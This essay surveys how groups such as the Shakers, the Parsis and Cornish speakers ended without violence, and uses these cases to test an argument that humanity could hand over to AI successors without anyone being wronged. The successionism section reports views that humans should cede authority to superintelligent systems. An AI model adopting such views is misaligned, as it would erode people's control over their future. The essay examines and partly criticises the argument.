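# Communities that ended through celibacy, assimilation or low fertility, as precedents for handing over to AI

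## How groups end without violence, and what is argued from it

Peoples, religious communities and language groups sometimes end without anyone killing their members or driving them out. The members have few children or none, fail to attract newcomers, marry outside the group, or raise their children in a neighbour's language, and after some generations the group no longer exists. Every member may live comfortably to old age while the group shrinks to nothing. In some cases the members have many living great-grandchildren who belong to other groups.

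Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently drawn on these endings to argue that AI systems could gently take humanity's place. They reason that if small groups have ended without anyone doing wrong, perhaps the whole species could too. The strength of that inference depends on what happened in the historical cases and how closely they resemble the proposed one.

### Four routes

A group that recruits only by birth ends when its members have too few children. The Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, have roughly halved in number since the 1940s, largely for this reason. When a group dies out purely because of low fertility, its line of descent ends, along with any practice that only members could carry out. Things that outsiders can take over, such as buildings, charities and books, continue without descendants to inherit them.

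A celibate community has no births, so all its new members must come from outside. The Shakers, a celibate Christian society in the United States, fell from several thousand members to a handful as converts stopped coming. This kind of decline ends an institution and a way of life, but the members' families carry on, since a Shaker's siblings who did not join were free to have children. It is also the easiest kind of ending to reverse. A few dozen converts could revive the community at any time, and even after the last member died, new believers could restart it from its writings.

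A group that ends through assimilation still leaves descendants. Its members adopt another group's language and customs and marry into it, until nobody can tell the two groups apart. According to *Ethnicity as Concept and Process*, an essay that draws on a study of immigrant languages, ethnic identity fades over three generations in most American ethnic groups, though not all, from immigrant fathers to their sons and grandsons. The group loses its shared name, its customs and the knowledge of who belongs, but the larger population may keep some of its surnames, dishes and words.

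Language shift, a community's move from one everyday language to another, usually takes two or three generations and need not change who marries whom. Cornish, the Celtic language of Cornwall in south-west England, once had thousands of speakers. Its last native speaker, meaning the last person to learn it at home as a child, was Dolly Pentreath, who died in December 1777, according to the textbook chapter *Language maintenance and shift*. Her death ended the chain of parents passing Cornish to their children, but Cornwall and its people, who by then spoke English, continued.

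These routes often overlap. A small community whose young people marry out also loses births, because the children of mixed couples may not grow up as members, and a family that has already changed its language will find it easier to marry the neighbours. A falling headcount is therefore not enough to tell whether a people is dying out or dispersing into the population around it, and anyone who wants to judge the ending needs to know which.

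### The arithmetic of shrinking

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at each age at the current rate for women of that age. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, the figure describes a single year, not the lifetime of any real generation of women. If many women postpone having children, the rate dips even when they go on to have as many as their mothers did.

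Replacement level is the fertility rate at which a population without migration holds its size, about 2.1 children per woman. The UN Population Division's *The end of high fertility* (2017) explains why it is above 2. Around 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women must have 2.05 children on average to produce one daughter each, and a little more to make up for daughters who die before they can have children. The level is higher where many children die.

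A group can have a total fertility rate of 0.9 with few childless women, for example if nine women in ten have one child each and the tenth has none. Each generation is then about 0.43 times the size of the one before (0.9 divided by the replacement rate of 2.1). A generation of 100,000 has about 43,000 children, 18,400 grandchildren and 7,900 great-grandchildren. At a fertility rate of F, a generation of size N becomes N × (F ÷ 2.1)ⁿ after n generations. Starting from 100,000 at a rate of 0.9, the expected number falls below one person after fourteen generations, or about four centuries if a generation lasts thirty years.

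A fertility rate of 0.9 is realistic. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* gives UN figures of about 1 for China and 0.8 for South Korea. Two-thirds of the world's people live in countries below replacement level, according to Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*, although the global rate is still 2.2.

The worked example tracks the size of each generation, and the total population falls later. Where earlier growth has left many women of childbearing age, births stay high for decades even as births per woman decline, which Our World in Data calls population momentum. The example also assumes that every child stays in the group. If a third of them leave, a fertility rate of 2.1 has the same effect as a rate of 1.4.

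Chance also matters in very small groups. In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) modelled family lines that start from one couple. Each woman has a random number of children around the average, and the line ends when a generation lacks either men or women. With equal numbers of boys and girls and no early deaths, they found that avoiding certain extinction takes about 2.7 children per woman. Yet six of their hundred simulated populations at a rate of 2.1 survived and kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with certain extinction below 2.7. The safer conclusion is that a community of a few families can easily die out at a fertility rate that would keep a nation's population steady.

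### What "voluntary" can mean

Calling a peaceful ending voluntary may mean that individuals chose freely. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted by Our World in Data, wrote that the Indian state of Kerala had reached a fertility rate of 1.7 "with no coercion, but mainly through the emergence of new values". Literate women and men had discussed what large families did to young mothers and came to want smaller families. Kerala's people are in no danger of vanishing, but the case shows that fertility can fall below replacement level without coercion.

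Other groups choose under pressure. Speakers of a minority language often give it up because they expect the majority language to bring their children better work and a higher social position. *Language maintenance and shift* describes Cornish as giving way under pressure from English, the language of prestige and of the state. Such parents do make a choice, and it may be a wise one. How free they were depends on why keeping the language would have put their children at a disadvantage. There may be fewer jobs in a small language just because few people speak it, in which case nobody has wronged the parents. But schools wrong them by punishing children for speaking the language, as do employers by turning its speakers away.

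Leaders can also decide for everyone, as when elders close a community to new members or a priesthood refuses to accept the children of mixed marriages. The decision may follow the group's rules and still go against what many members want.

Often, though, nobody decides that the group should end. It ends because of the separate choices its members make about whom to marry and how many children to have. Every member might want the group to continue and still make choices that help end it. A couple who choose to have one child have not thereby consented to the end of their people, and children have no say in which language they hear at home.

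### AI succession and the argument from precedent

AI succession means AI systems taking humanity's place, either in control of the world or as its only inhabitants. Successionists think this would be acceptable or good. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes them as people who see AI as "our rightful heir", even if humans go extinct. Torres finds the term too narrow, because many who reject it still want transformed, machine-merged descendants to displace the biological species. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists accept replacement but oppose any destruction of living people. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, separates human extinction from "handover", in which people live on in comfort but no longer direct their future, and asks where the consent of most of humanity would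 come in. People in the industry now openly disagree about handover. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some staff at the AI company Anthropic think humanity should cede authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected any surrender of human free will the same day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

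The argument from precedent concerns the version in which humans disappear. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Some groups have come to an end although nobody killed their members or drove them out.
2. In at least some of these cases the members' own free choices brought the end about, and the ending wronged nobody.
3. Humanity could end through free choices of the same kind, with AI systems as its successor.
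4. Endings that are alike in every morally relevant respect deserve the same moral judgement.
5. The end of humanity would be like those earlier endings in every morally relevant respect.
6. Therefore humanity could end, with AI as its successor, without anyone being wronged.

The historical part of the argument needs only one example of a blameless ending, so a critic cannot defeat it by showing that most assimilation happened under duress. The argument depends far more on the claim that humanity's ending would resemble that example. If the only blameless endings turn out to be those of celibate societies whose neighbours went on having children, humanity's ending would have to resemble theirs.

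The conclusion is also weaker than what most successionists want, since an act can wrong nobody and still be a bad idea. Some successionists don't rely on history at all. Shiller, for example, proposes in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity let itself die out gradually in favour of artificial beings with better lives, and bases the argument on what people owe to future generations.

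### Wrong, loss and continuation

When people say a group ended "peacefully", they often conflate three questions: whether anyone was wronged, whether anything of value was lost, and whether what came after continued the group.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2020) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological suffering. She argues from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong only if a person could reasonably object to the principle behind it. On that view, only the harms to existing people count. If her position is applied to a dwindling community, only its living members could be wronged. The last few, for instance, may have nobody to look after them or to worship with.

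A group's peaceful end might also wrong people who are not alive at the time, either possible future people or the dead. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) dispute the assumption that merely possible people can have no claim to be brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* argues that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Many small religious communities have such forebears and tell their children about them. But if the argument holds for every group, we must also accept the strong claim that the dead have a complaint against anyone who marries outside the group.

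Something valuable can be lost even when nobody is harmed. When a language dies out, for example, its songs and jokes may disappear too, even if every former speaker is better off. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) cites philosophers who think that existing things of value should be conserved and that humanity is one of them. He also cites some who think the rest of nature would be better off without humans. A person can therefore accept Finneron-Burns's account of who has a complaint and still think the end of civilisation would be a terrible loss, or think that some groups had customs nobody should miss.

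The remaining question is who counts as a group's successor, meaning whoever carries on its language, practices, works or place after it has gone. This need not be a descendant, and some groups may have descendants who don't succeed them in any sense they would have cared about. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) is a mathematical treatment written mainly with modified AI systems in mind. It argues that even if an unbroken chain of changes links a later thing to an earlier one, it can still be open whether the later thing should count as the same one continuing. History can establish the chain, but deciding whether to recognise the successor takes a further standard, and people disagree about what it should be.

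Mogensen describes several possible tests of whether humanity as a whole survives. The first is whether the species *Homo sapiens* survives, but he doubts that this is what people care about, since many would see a future full of computer-run copies of human minds as very different from extinction. A second test is how closely future beings resemble present people in mind and body. A third allows any amount of difference, provided that people had good reason to accept each step on the way, above all each change in values. AI systems quite unlike humans would fail the second test however gently they took over, but they might pass the third.

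## The Shakers: a celibate society that depended on converts

The Shakers, formally the United Society of Believers in Christ's Second Appearing, live without sex, marriage or private property. Although they depend on recruits from outside, their numbers grew for more than half a century, and a few members remain today. Adults who joined knew they were giving up having children, so the Shakers are a promising candidate for a community whose ending wronged nobody.

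### How a celibate society grew

In *The Shakers Timeline* (World Religions and Spirituality Project), the political scientist Maciej Potz traces the society to a group of ecstatic worshippers that formed in Manchester, England, in 1747. Ann Lee, a working-class woman with an unhappy marriage, came to believe that sexual desire was the root of most evil. She took over the group and in 1774 sailed to America with eight companions. Mobs there beat the Shakers and tarred and feathered them, but their missionaries won many converts, especially among Baptists whom the religious revivals of the day had left exhausted and disillusioned. After Lee died in 1784, her successors gathered the converts into villages that held all goods in common.

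Shakers taught that Christ's thousand-year kingdom had quietly begun and that they were living in it. They gave up sex to live that life. Nobody joined to end the society, and for a long time there was little reason to expect it to end.

*An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) describes villages made up of "families" of 50 to 100 unrelated people who lived and worked together. Newcomers spent about a year in a novitiate, the Gathering Order, before signing a covenant that transferred their property to the society. Many arrived with relatives. *The "Not-So-Faithful" Believers* (Stein, 1997) cites the ministry's journals for November 1833, when three men of one family came to the village at Watervliet, New York, followed two days later by the mother, five more children and the family's lodger. Villages separated husbands from wives and raised the children communally. Shakers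 also took in orphans and children whose parents could not keep them, at a time when few other places in America did.

In the long run, the size of a society without births equals the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. With 200 recruits a year and an average stay of twenty years, it would settle at 4,000 members. It would settle at 2,000 if only 100 people joined each year, or if 200 joined but stayed an average of ten years.

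### How many Shakers there were

Coşgel gives 1,373 Shakers in eleven communities in 1800. Census takers in 1850 counted 3,842 in 21 communities between Maine and Kentucky, the highest figure in any US census. By 1920 only 12 communities were left. Paterwic, in *The Shaker Peace Conference of 1905*, puts the peak earlier, with a little over 4,000 Shakers in 1820, never more than 4,200 in the next twenty years, and a decline after 1840. Fewer than 2,500 remained by 1874. In early 1904 the Shakers counted themselves at a Yale student's request and found 693.

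Other sources give higher figures for peak membership. Potz gives 4,000 to 4,500, and *With new member in Maine*, from the public radio station WBUR, gives about 5,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* puts the peak at more than 6,000. Beliefnet (2006) gives as many as 6,000 in the 1860s, when, according to Paterwic, the society was well into its decline.

Part of the difference probably comes from who counts as a Shaker. Stein describes a constant stream of people who stayed for a night, a month or a winter and then left. He thinks short-term Shakers probably outnumbered long-term ones over the society's history, and says there is no reliable estimate of how many passed through. Counting everyone who lived in a village during a year gives a much higher total than counting the residents on one day. The figures near 4,000 fit the census and are more credible.

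Even census totals can overstate the society's strength, because they include children. *Tyringham by the Numbers* (Paterwic, 2013) lists adults separately for one small Massachusetts village. Tyringham had 92 Shakers in 1820, of whom 73 were adults, and 91 in 1850, of whom only 46 were adults. The total barely changed, but the number of adults fell by more than a third. Children made up the difference, and most of them could be expected to leave when they grew up. Tyringham dissolved in April 1875, the first Shaker community to close for lack of members.

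### Why the numbers fell

Celibacy made the Shakers dependent on recruits, but it cannot by itself explain their decline, because they were also celibate while they grew from nine people to about 4,000. The kinds of people who joined changed, and so did how long they stayed.

The economic historian John Murray studied both, building on earlier work by William Sims Bainbridge and Priscilla Brewer. According to Coşgel, Murray started from the idea that people weighed life among the Shakers against the living they could make outside. One of his studies used the entry and exit dates of members of the Church Family at New Lebanon, New York, the society's headquarters, from 1785 to 1882. Over time, more recruits came from big American and British cities, and they were much less likely to stay than recruits from farms and small towns. Membership rose during downturns in the American economy. Men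 who joined during a downturn were less likely to stay, but women who did so were not.

Murray also found that people who joined as adults tended to stay longer than those who came as children, even though the children grew up with Shaker habits and friends. Adult converts had chosen the life, whereas children had come with a parent or been placed there. The result suggests that a celibate society can't easily replace converts with children it raises. It also makes the later loss of the orphans look less decisive than some accounts imply, since most had been leaving anyway. Charles Thompson, who spent thirty years as a liaison between the Shakers and outsiders, told the Los Angeles Times that this pool of possible members shrank greatly once orphanages opened elsewhere. The Catholic magazine Commonweal adds that stricter state laws eventually took away the Shakers' right to adopt. The Shakers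 did lose members through these changes, since a few orphans had stayed for life and some had become leaders.

In another study, Murray looked at whether members signed their names on covenants and entrance agreements at North Union, Ohio, and South Union, Kentucky. He used signatures as a rough test of literacy, and literacy as a sign of skill. The early Shakers were literate and skilled, but later recruits were less literate than both the established members and the people living nearby. Stein reports from the same research that by the middle of the nineteenth century, literate members were also more likely to leave than illiterate ones. Economists would predict this in a commune where everyone gets the same share however much they produce, because equal shares attract less able people and give more able members a reason to leave.

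Coşgel concludes that the changing quality of members may have been the main cause of the nineteenth-century decline. The evidence is too limited to establish this. It comes from two western villages, and the ability to sign one's name is a poor guide to whether somebody will make a good farmer or a faithful Shaker. Literacy may also have fallen because wages and opportunities outside were improving, in which case fewer people would have joined, and the most skilled would have had the least reason to.

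Murray's other work rules out early death and hired labour as rival explanations for the villages' decline. Shakers died of tuberculosis at unusually high rates, probably because they lived close together and did not isolate the sick. Yet a young Shaker could expect to live at least ten years longer than young adults in the other populations he compared. Using Shaker account books and an 1874 survey of all the communities, Murray also found that villages with more hired hands were less likely to close, although some had suspected that hired labour weakened them.

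Canterbury, New Hampshire, shows how much retention mattered. According to Paterwic, more than 225 people joined there in the 1880s, drawn partly by the Shaker newspaper that the village published. If people had kept joining at that rate and stayed ten years on average, Canterbury would have had about 225 members. In 1904 it had 100, which still made it the largest Shaker community in the country. Villages that few outsiders visited had even fewer potential converts. Paterwic (2003) notes that hundreds of outsiders visited the Shakers at Hancock and New Lebanon, while Tyringham was mostly hidden from view and got little help from the society's leaders in hard times.

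### How free members were to leave

Shaker leaders rarely turned anyone away or expelled anyone, and adults could leave when they liked. Stein describes Ruben Treadway, who left New Lebanon, came back in March 1831 to confess his lies, left again, and was begging for readmission by late April. Bertha Lindsay, who came to Canterbury in 1905 as an eight-year-old orphan and later led the society, recalled that a couple who fell in love would leave with a blessing, a sack of flour, a horse and $100. She told the Los Angeles Times that she thought of leaving at about 17 and never regretted staying.

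Earlier Shakers were not always so gracious about people who left. In the journals Stein read, they called them "flesh hunters" and compared one group to dogs returning to their vomit. Leaving could also separate a parent from her children. Mary Dyer joined the village at Enfield, New Hampshire, around 1810 with her husband and children, and after a year or so decided to leave. Her husband and the village leaders stopped her from taking her two youngest children, and she spent the next three decades fighting the Shakers in the courts, the legislature and print. Her published charges against Ann Lee were wild, but her complaint about the children was serious.

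Cases like hers show that Shakers sometimes wronged people, but not that the society's decline wronged anyone. The society shrank mostly because adults chose to leave and outsiders chose not to join, and neither group owed the Shakers its labour or belief.

### The closing of the membership

By the mid-twentieth century most of the remaining Shakers were elderly women. The last brother at Canterbury died in 1939, and in 1950 the village had 16 sisters aged between 46 and 83. They could no longer run their farm without hired hands and supported themselves partly by sewing and selling baked goods, according to *Bud Thompson*, a profile of a friend of the sisters. Sabbathday Lake in Maine was the only other village to survive past 1960.

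Lindsay said that three eldresses, Gertrude, Emma and Ida, closed the covenant in 1957 after months of prayer, which meant that nobody new could sign it and become a Shaker. Other accounts give later dates. Potz writes that Eldress Emma King, the society's formal leader, refused all converts in 1963 and urged the Maine Shakers to do the same, while Commonweal dates the closing to 1965. The eldresses may have decided the matter for themselves in 1957 and pressed it on Maine only later, once it had become a practical question.

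Theodore Johnson, a convert who joined Sabbathday Lake in 1960, made it practical. He wrote about Shaker theology, organised a library, started a magazine, revived some of the old industries and brought back communal worship. King opposed his admission, but the Maine Shakers kept him. In the long quarrel that followed, they lost their payments from the Shaker Central Trust Fund, which held the assets of villages that had closed.

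The two communities then disagreed about who was a Shaker. In 1988 Lindsay counted seven, all women, two at Canterbury and five at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Three men and a woman in their twenties and thirties had moved to Sabbathday Lake in the previous ten years, but she did not recognise them as Shakers, because the covenant they needed to sign was locked in Canterbury's safe. "Membership is closed forever," she said. The last sister at Canterbury died in 1992. The village was open to paying visitors as a museum while she and Lindsay lived there.

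The validity of the closing is still disputed. Potz accepts that refusing new members did not formally close the covenant under Shaker law. Arnold Hadd, who joined Sabbathday Lake in 1978 at age 21, rejects the whole account. When a Commonweal writer told him that Canterbury had voted to close the ranks, he called this "a false statement".

### Was it "institutional suicide"?

Potz, in his profile for the World Religions and Spirituality Project, calls the refusal of new members "institutional suicide", meaning that the leaders knowingly condemned Shakerism to extinction as a religious group. The charge is strong because the refusal was a decision, unlike the slow loss of members before it. Everyone involved knew that a celibate society that admits nobody will end. At least one person wanted to join. The eldresses also wanted the rule to apply to people in Maine who had not agreed to it.

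The eldresses can be defended, though. A village that accepts a novice has a duty to teach her, live alongside her and eventually leave her with other Shakers for company. A few ageing sisters who already depended on hired labour had good reason to doubt they could do this. A woman who joined at 25 might have spent her middle age nursing the others and her old age alone. Earlier generations could rely on other villages. When Union Village in Ohio was sold in 1912, Canterbury sent young sisters, who looked after the elderly Shakers there until 1920. By the 1950s there were few young sisters left to send.

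The leaders also had a financial reason to be cautious about admitting new members. As members died, the land and savings of a society that had once numbered thousands came under the control of very few people. Commonweal reports that some observers think the leaders feared outsiders would join to plunder what was left, while others suspect they were wary of 1960s youth culture. Both are guesses about motive, but the first fear would have been reasonable, because many people had joined in the past for food, shelter or work.

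The sisters also had a religious reason for accepting the end. Lindsay said Ann Lee had foretold a time when the Shakers could be counted on two hands, after which there would be no more. Lindsay found the end "very sad" but saw it as fulfilling the prophecy. On this view, the leaders were obeying their founder when they declined to prolong the society, and Lindsay thought ordinary members should follow the leaders.

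The evidence from Maine supports both sides. Hadd told the Sun Journal in 2025 that close to 30 people had joined Sabbathday Lake and then left during his first 47 years there, which is roughly what a pessimist at Canterbury would have predicted. Potz himself writes that admitting new members did not much change the group's prospects. If so, refusing them probably harmed the society less than the word "suicide" implies. Still, Sabbathday Lake remained a working religious community for decades after Canterbury's last sister died, even without its share of the trust fund. Nobody knows how it would have fared with that money and Canterbury's support.

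The defence is strongest for the eldresses' decision about their own village. No outsider had a right to be admitted to Canterbury, and the sisters there could reasonably choose to finish their lives without novices. The defence is weak for the payments, because the villages behind the fund had been built up by people who gave everything they owned to the Shaker life, and Shakers in Maine were still trying to live it. If the dead can be wronged, as Kaczmarek and Beard argue, those donors have a better complaint than most. The living Shakers in Maine also have a complaint, whether or not the dead can be wronged.

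### The community in 2026

Sister Frances Carr died at Sabbathday Lake in 2017, leaving only Hadd and June Carpenter, a former librarian who had joined in 1989. On a strict view, the Shakers ended with Carr's death. Religion News Service called her the "last" Shaker, in quotation marks, and said her death was at least the symbolic end of an era, whichever side one took in the dispute.

April Baxter first heard of the village when she bought a pack of hard cider while visiting her sister in Maine and looked up the town where it was made. She first visited in September 2024, after three years in an Episcopal convent, and moved in the following spring at the age of 59. Newspapers and radio stations reported that the number of Shakers had risen to three, but Baxter was then a novice, not a full member. The community decides at the end of a novice's first year whether she may continue, and it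 can accept her as a full member only after five years.

Carpenter died on 3 November 2026, aged 88. Enking's report for Maine Public was headlined *One of three remaining Shakers has died*. An Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine*, describes Baxter as a member and says that a novice, Mac Imes, joined earlier in the year. So the village has three residents living as Shakers, though none of them is a Shaker by Canterbury's rule. Only Hadd has been there for the five years that full membership requires, and Baxter cannot reach that point before 2030.

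Sabbathday Lake restricts whom it admits, even though it needs converts to survive. Applicants must be single, healthy, free of debt and without dependents, so the community is now far more selective than the nineteenth-century villages were. Its members do not go out to preach. Michael Graham, the village director, told WBUR that about thirty years ago he asked Hadd whether he had what it took to become a Shaker. Hadd answered, "Nay, you don't have the faith," and Graham has worked there ever since.

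### How people have judged the ending

Many outsiders have grown fonder of the Shakers as their numbers have fallen. In *American Shakers*, Potz describes a religion close to extinction whose image and products have passed into mainstream American culture. He thinks this became possible because Americans stopped seeing celibate, pacifist communists as a threat to private property and the family. Collectors discovered the furniture as the villages closed, and some pieces now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. "Simple Gifts", written by a Shaker elder in the 1840s, is familiar even to people who know nothing about Shaker beliefs. The popular picture of peaceful seekers among beautiful chairs leaves out most of the theology and the tarring and feathering that Shakers suffered, and Potz calls it romanticised and sentimental.

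While Emma King was closing buildings and villages, people kept asking the sisters at Canterbury to sell their furniture, tools, music and documents. More people admired Shaker chairs than wanted to live as Shakers. When Commonweal asked Hadd about a well-known documentary and a museum village in Massachusetts, he wrote that neither represents Shakerism and that only the Shakers do.

Some commentators regret the loss of the religion itself, which can be a loss even if nobody did anything wrong. After Carr's death, Religion Dispatches' *With the Death of One of the Last Three Shakers* argued that the world was smaller without her, especially because she belonged to a tradition that offered some utopian promise against "the machinery of state and industry".

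Hadd does not accept that Shakerism is ending. "For me, Shakerism is the truth, and the truth can't die," he told the Sun Journal. He believes God will keep sending people as long as the community does God's work. This is a statement of faith, and membership figures can't refute it, since he has never expected large numbers. "It's always been a few," he told Commonweal, a point that also bears on the old charge that celibacy would end humanity. But in the same 2017 conversation, he described his life there as both "a wonderful privilege" and "a dreary, horrible existence", with responsibility for the barn, the cooking, the business and the visitors.

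Much of the Shakers' property, records and outside support would remain after the last Shaker died. Canterbury's sisters gave 600 acres and 22 buildings to a nonprofit corporation in 1972. At Sabbathday Lake, Carpenter spent years cataloguing the society's records so that researchers could use them, and The New York Times' *There Are Only Two Shakers Left* (2024) reported a federal grant of $750,000 towards restoring the herb house. Bouchard, in *Sabbathday Lake Shaker Village*, writes that nonprofit partners will preserve the settlement if it ever has no members. The Friends of the Shakers, a supporters' group, has more than a thousand people who share the society's values but will not commit to the full Shaker life. Baxter counts the staff, volunteers and visitors as part of "who we are".

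Hadd takes a stricter view. When a well-wisher assured him that the Sunday meetings would go on even if there were no Shakers left, he replied, "There's no Shaker meeting without a Shaker."

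## If everyone were celibate: Augustine, the Shakers and Tolstoy on the end of the human race

Outsiders used to ask the Shakers what would become of the world if everyone joined them. The question is much older than the Shakers, because Christians had praised celibacy since Paul and their critics had long seen that this might lead to human extinction. The objection is that if celibacy is the best way to live, everyone ought to be celibate, and humanity would then die out. On this view, a way of life that would end humanity cannot be the best one.

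Augustine, the Shakers and Leo Tolstoy all answered in writing the objection that universal celibacy would end the human race, and all were at some point willing to see that happen. Their reasons matter because they are among the few people who have considered and approved of a voluntary, bloodless end to humanity.

### Augustine's welcome

Around the year 401, in chapter 10 of *On the Good of Marriage*, Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, answered some people's complaint that the human race could not continue if all men gave up sex. He replies that he wishes they all would. The City of God, his name for the community of those who will live with God for ever, would then fill much faster, and the world would end sooner.

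Augustine requires that people abstain out of love, with a pure heart and a sincere faith, so a population that stopped having children because of the expense would not satisfy him. He cites Paul, who told the Christians of Corinth that the time was short and that he wished everyone were unmarried, as he was. Augustine concludes that "at this time" only people who cannot control their desire ought to marry.

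This advice is milder than Augustine's wish, because following it would end humanity only if everybody were capable of lifelong abstinence, and he plainly expects that many are not. A world without births supplies no new citizens for the City, but the wish still makes sense if God wants a limited number of citizens and can find them among people already born.

### The Shakers' replies

Calvin Green and Seth Youngs Wells gave a much longer answer in *A Summary View of the Millennial Church*, which the Shakers published in 1823 and reissued in 1848. They fairly present the objection that if the whole world lived by Shaker doctrine, the human race would be gone in little more than a hundred years. That estimate is about right, because after the last birth humanity could last no longer than one long human lifetime.

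The Shakers begin by using the objection as evidence for celibacy. They argue that abstinence cannot be a worldly principle if it would end the world, and that it must be a heavenly one because it also follows Christ's example and masters natural passion. Only the appeal to Christ supports this conclusion, because a plague could empty the world too.

Green and Wells then question the objectors' motives. They argue that people who say they fear extinction really fear losing their pleasures. Their proof is that leading Christians approve of wars that kill millions to satisfy the ambition of rulers, and nobody complains then that the human race might die out. Green and Wells also reject any duty to preserve lust so that the world can carry on.

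They also remind Christian readers that most churches already expect the world to end in fire. A spiritual fire that lets people give up their lusts and be saved seems to them more merciful than literal brimstone, which would destroy the wicked all at once and leave them no hope. They believe the spiritual fire is already burning in the Shakers, and that the world has ended for anyone whose lust, pride and greed it has consumed. On this reading, the end of the world is a change inside a person, so it can happen while other people continue to have children.

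These replies rest on a division of humanity into two groups. The children of this world follow Adam, whose task was to populate the earth, while the children of God follow Christ, the second Adam, who populates heaven by redeeming souls that already exist. Green and Wells say that nobody can do both, any more than a man can travel east and west at once. They insist that celibacy is worthless unless people choose it freely. They condemn the popes who forced it on the clergy, and they call marriage a civil right that the Shakers have never wished to interfere with.

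Green and Wells's position is not wholly consistent. If marriage is simply the lower of two ways of life, the world can continue. But they also write that nobody who lives under the gospel as now revealed can be saved without renouncing procreation altogether, which would give everyone an overwhelming reason to stop. They make an exception for people such as the biblical patriarchs, who died before the gospel came and could be purified afterwards, but it did not cover their readers.

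Later Shaker writers relied more on the division into two groups. Frederick Evans, an elder at New Lebanon, wrote in the *Shakers Compendium* (1859) that Shakers do not condemn marriage as an institution of "the world", though they think couples should use sex only to have children. Anna White and Leila Taylor, in *Shakerism, Its Meaning and Message* (1904), call the old question of what would happen if everyone were celibate "trite". They joke that letting the world run out might not be a bad idea, given the condition of many of the people in it, but they see no danger of it because most people are not spiritually ready to hear the call. Humanity, they write, has always included an order that reproduces and an order of celibates, and they expect it always will. They also quote a Shaker tract, without naming its author, which advises married people to live a little more like Shakers so that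 fewer of their children die young.

By 1904 there were fewer than 700 Shakers, too few for anyone to seriously fear that they would end the human race. Their answer had become easier to accept, but it no longer addressed the objection directly. Green and Wells had been prepared to defend the end of the race, whereas White and Taylor mostly said that it would not happen.

### Tolstoy's ideal

Tolstoy came to a similar view before he read the Shakers. In the autumn of 1888 he advised his friend Vladimir Chertkov, who published cheap books for peasants, that married couples should live as brother and sister as far as they could. Chertkov was willing to try, but he wondered whether the future of humanity depended on people being too weak and sinful to abstain. If so, the birth of a child, which he thought holy in itself, would be an accidental result of failing to resist sin.

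Tolstoy replied on 6 November in a long letter. He compared sexual desire to steam in a boiler, which will open the safety valve when the pressure is high enough, however firmly people try to keep it shut. There would therefore be children as long as they were needed. He thought that people who defended sex by appealing to the survival of the race were lying, because they really cared about their own pleasure. If the human animal did die out, he would be no sorrier for it than for the ichthyosaurs, provided that love continued among beings able to love. He believed that if people gave up lust out of love, their love would grow immeasurably and they would no longer need the human race to continue.

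Tolstoy was working on *The Kreutzer Sonata* when letters and pamphlets from the American Shakers reached him. In his diary for 9 April 1889 he called them excellent and thought it strange that they had come just as he was preoccupied with the subject. The next day he told Chertkov that he disagreed with the Shakers' solution of celibacy but found it far more reasonable than marriage as everyone accepted it. On 13 April he noted that the question was still open.

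Tolstoy later exchanged letters with Evans. According to the blog post *Tolstoy and the Shaker*, he wrote in February 1891 that he could not criticise the tracts Evans had sent because he agreed with everything in them. He had probably moved closer to the Shakers by then, although these may have been different tracts, or he may have said this out of politeness to an old man he admired.

In Tolstoy's novella *The Kreutzer Sonata*, Pozdnyshev, who has killed his wife out of jealousy, tells his story on a train and denounces sexual love. When a fellow passenger asks how the human race would continue without it, Pozdnyshev asks why the human race should continue. He says that if life has a purpose, it ought to stop once that purpose is achieved. Many readers wrote to ask what Tolstoy himself meant, since the speaker was a murderer. He answered in an Afterword of 1890, which Aylmer Maude translated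 for *Essays and Letters* (1904).

In the Afterword, Tolstoy first points out that the idea that the human race will end is not new, since religious people hold it as a dogma and scientists infer it from the cooling of the sun. This is a weak reply, because it still matters when the human race ends, just as it matters when a person dies even though everyone dies eventually.

Tolstoy's main reply is that his objectors confuse a rule with an ideal. People can keep a rule completely, such as resting on the Sabbath, but an ideal gives a direction, as a compass does, and they can always get closer to it without ever reaching it. He regards perfect chastity as such an ideal, and as part of the larger ideal of loving God and other people. He says that those who fall short should treat their first sexual relationship as a lifelong marriage, bring up their children well and keep trying to live more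 chastely. He argues that saying such striving would end the human race is like saying that people would perish if they tried to love their enemies instead of struggling for existence.

The comparison with loving one's enemies fails because growing chastity lowers the birth rate. Humanity would disappear long before it reached perfect chastity. At 1.4 children per woman, two-thirds of replacement level, a generation of a billion would fall below one person after 52 generations, or about 1,560 years. Tolstoy could answer, as he did to Chertkov, that people will always give in to desire often enough to prevent this. But then the survival of the race does depend on human weakness, which is what troubled Chertkov.

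Tolstoy also makes a more practical argument in the Afterword, that with millions of children dying for lack of food, anyone who wants to serve humanity would do better to save and raise them than to have new ones. He writes that a Christian could marry without a sense of moral failure only if he were sure that all existing children were provided for.

### Ingersoll's attack

The American lecturer Robert Ingersoll, famous for his attacks on Christianity, answered the novella in an essay reprinted in *On Tolstoy*. He thought Tolstoy sincere and defended the public's right to read him after the US Postmaster General barred the book from the mails. But he called the story brutal and absurd and its author "unconsciously the enemy of mankind".

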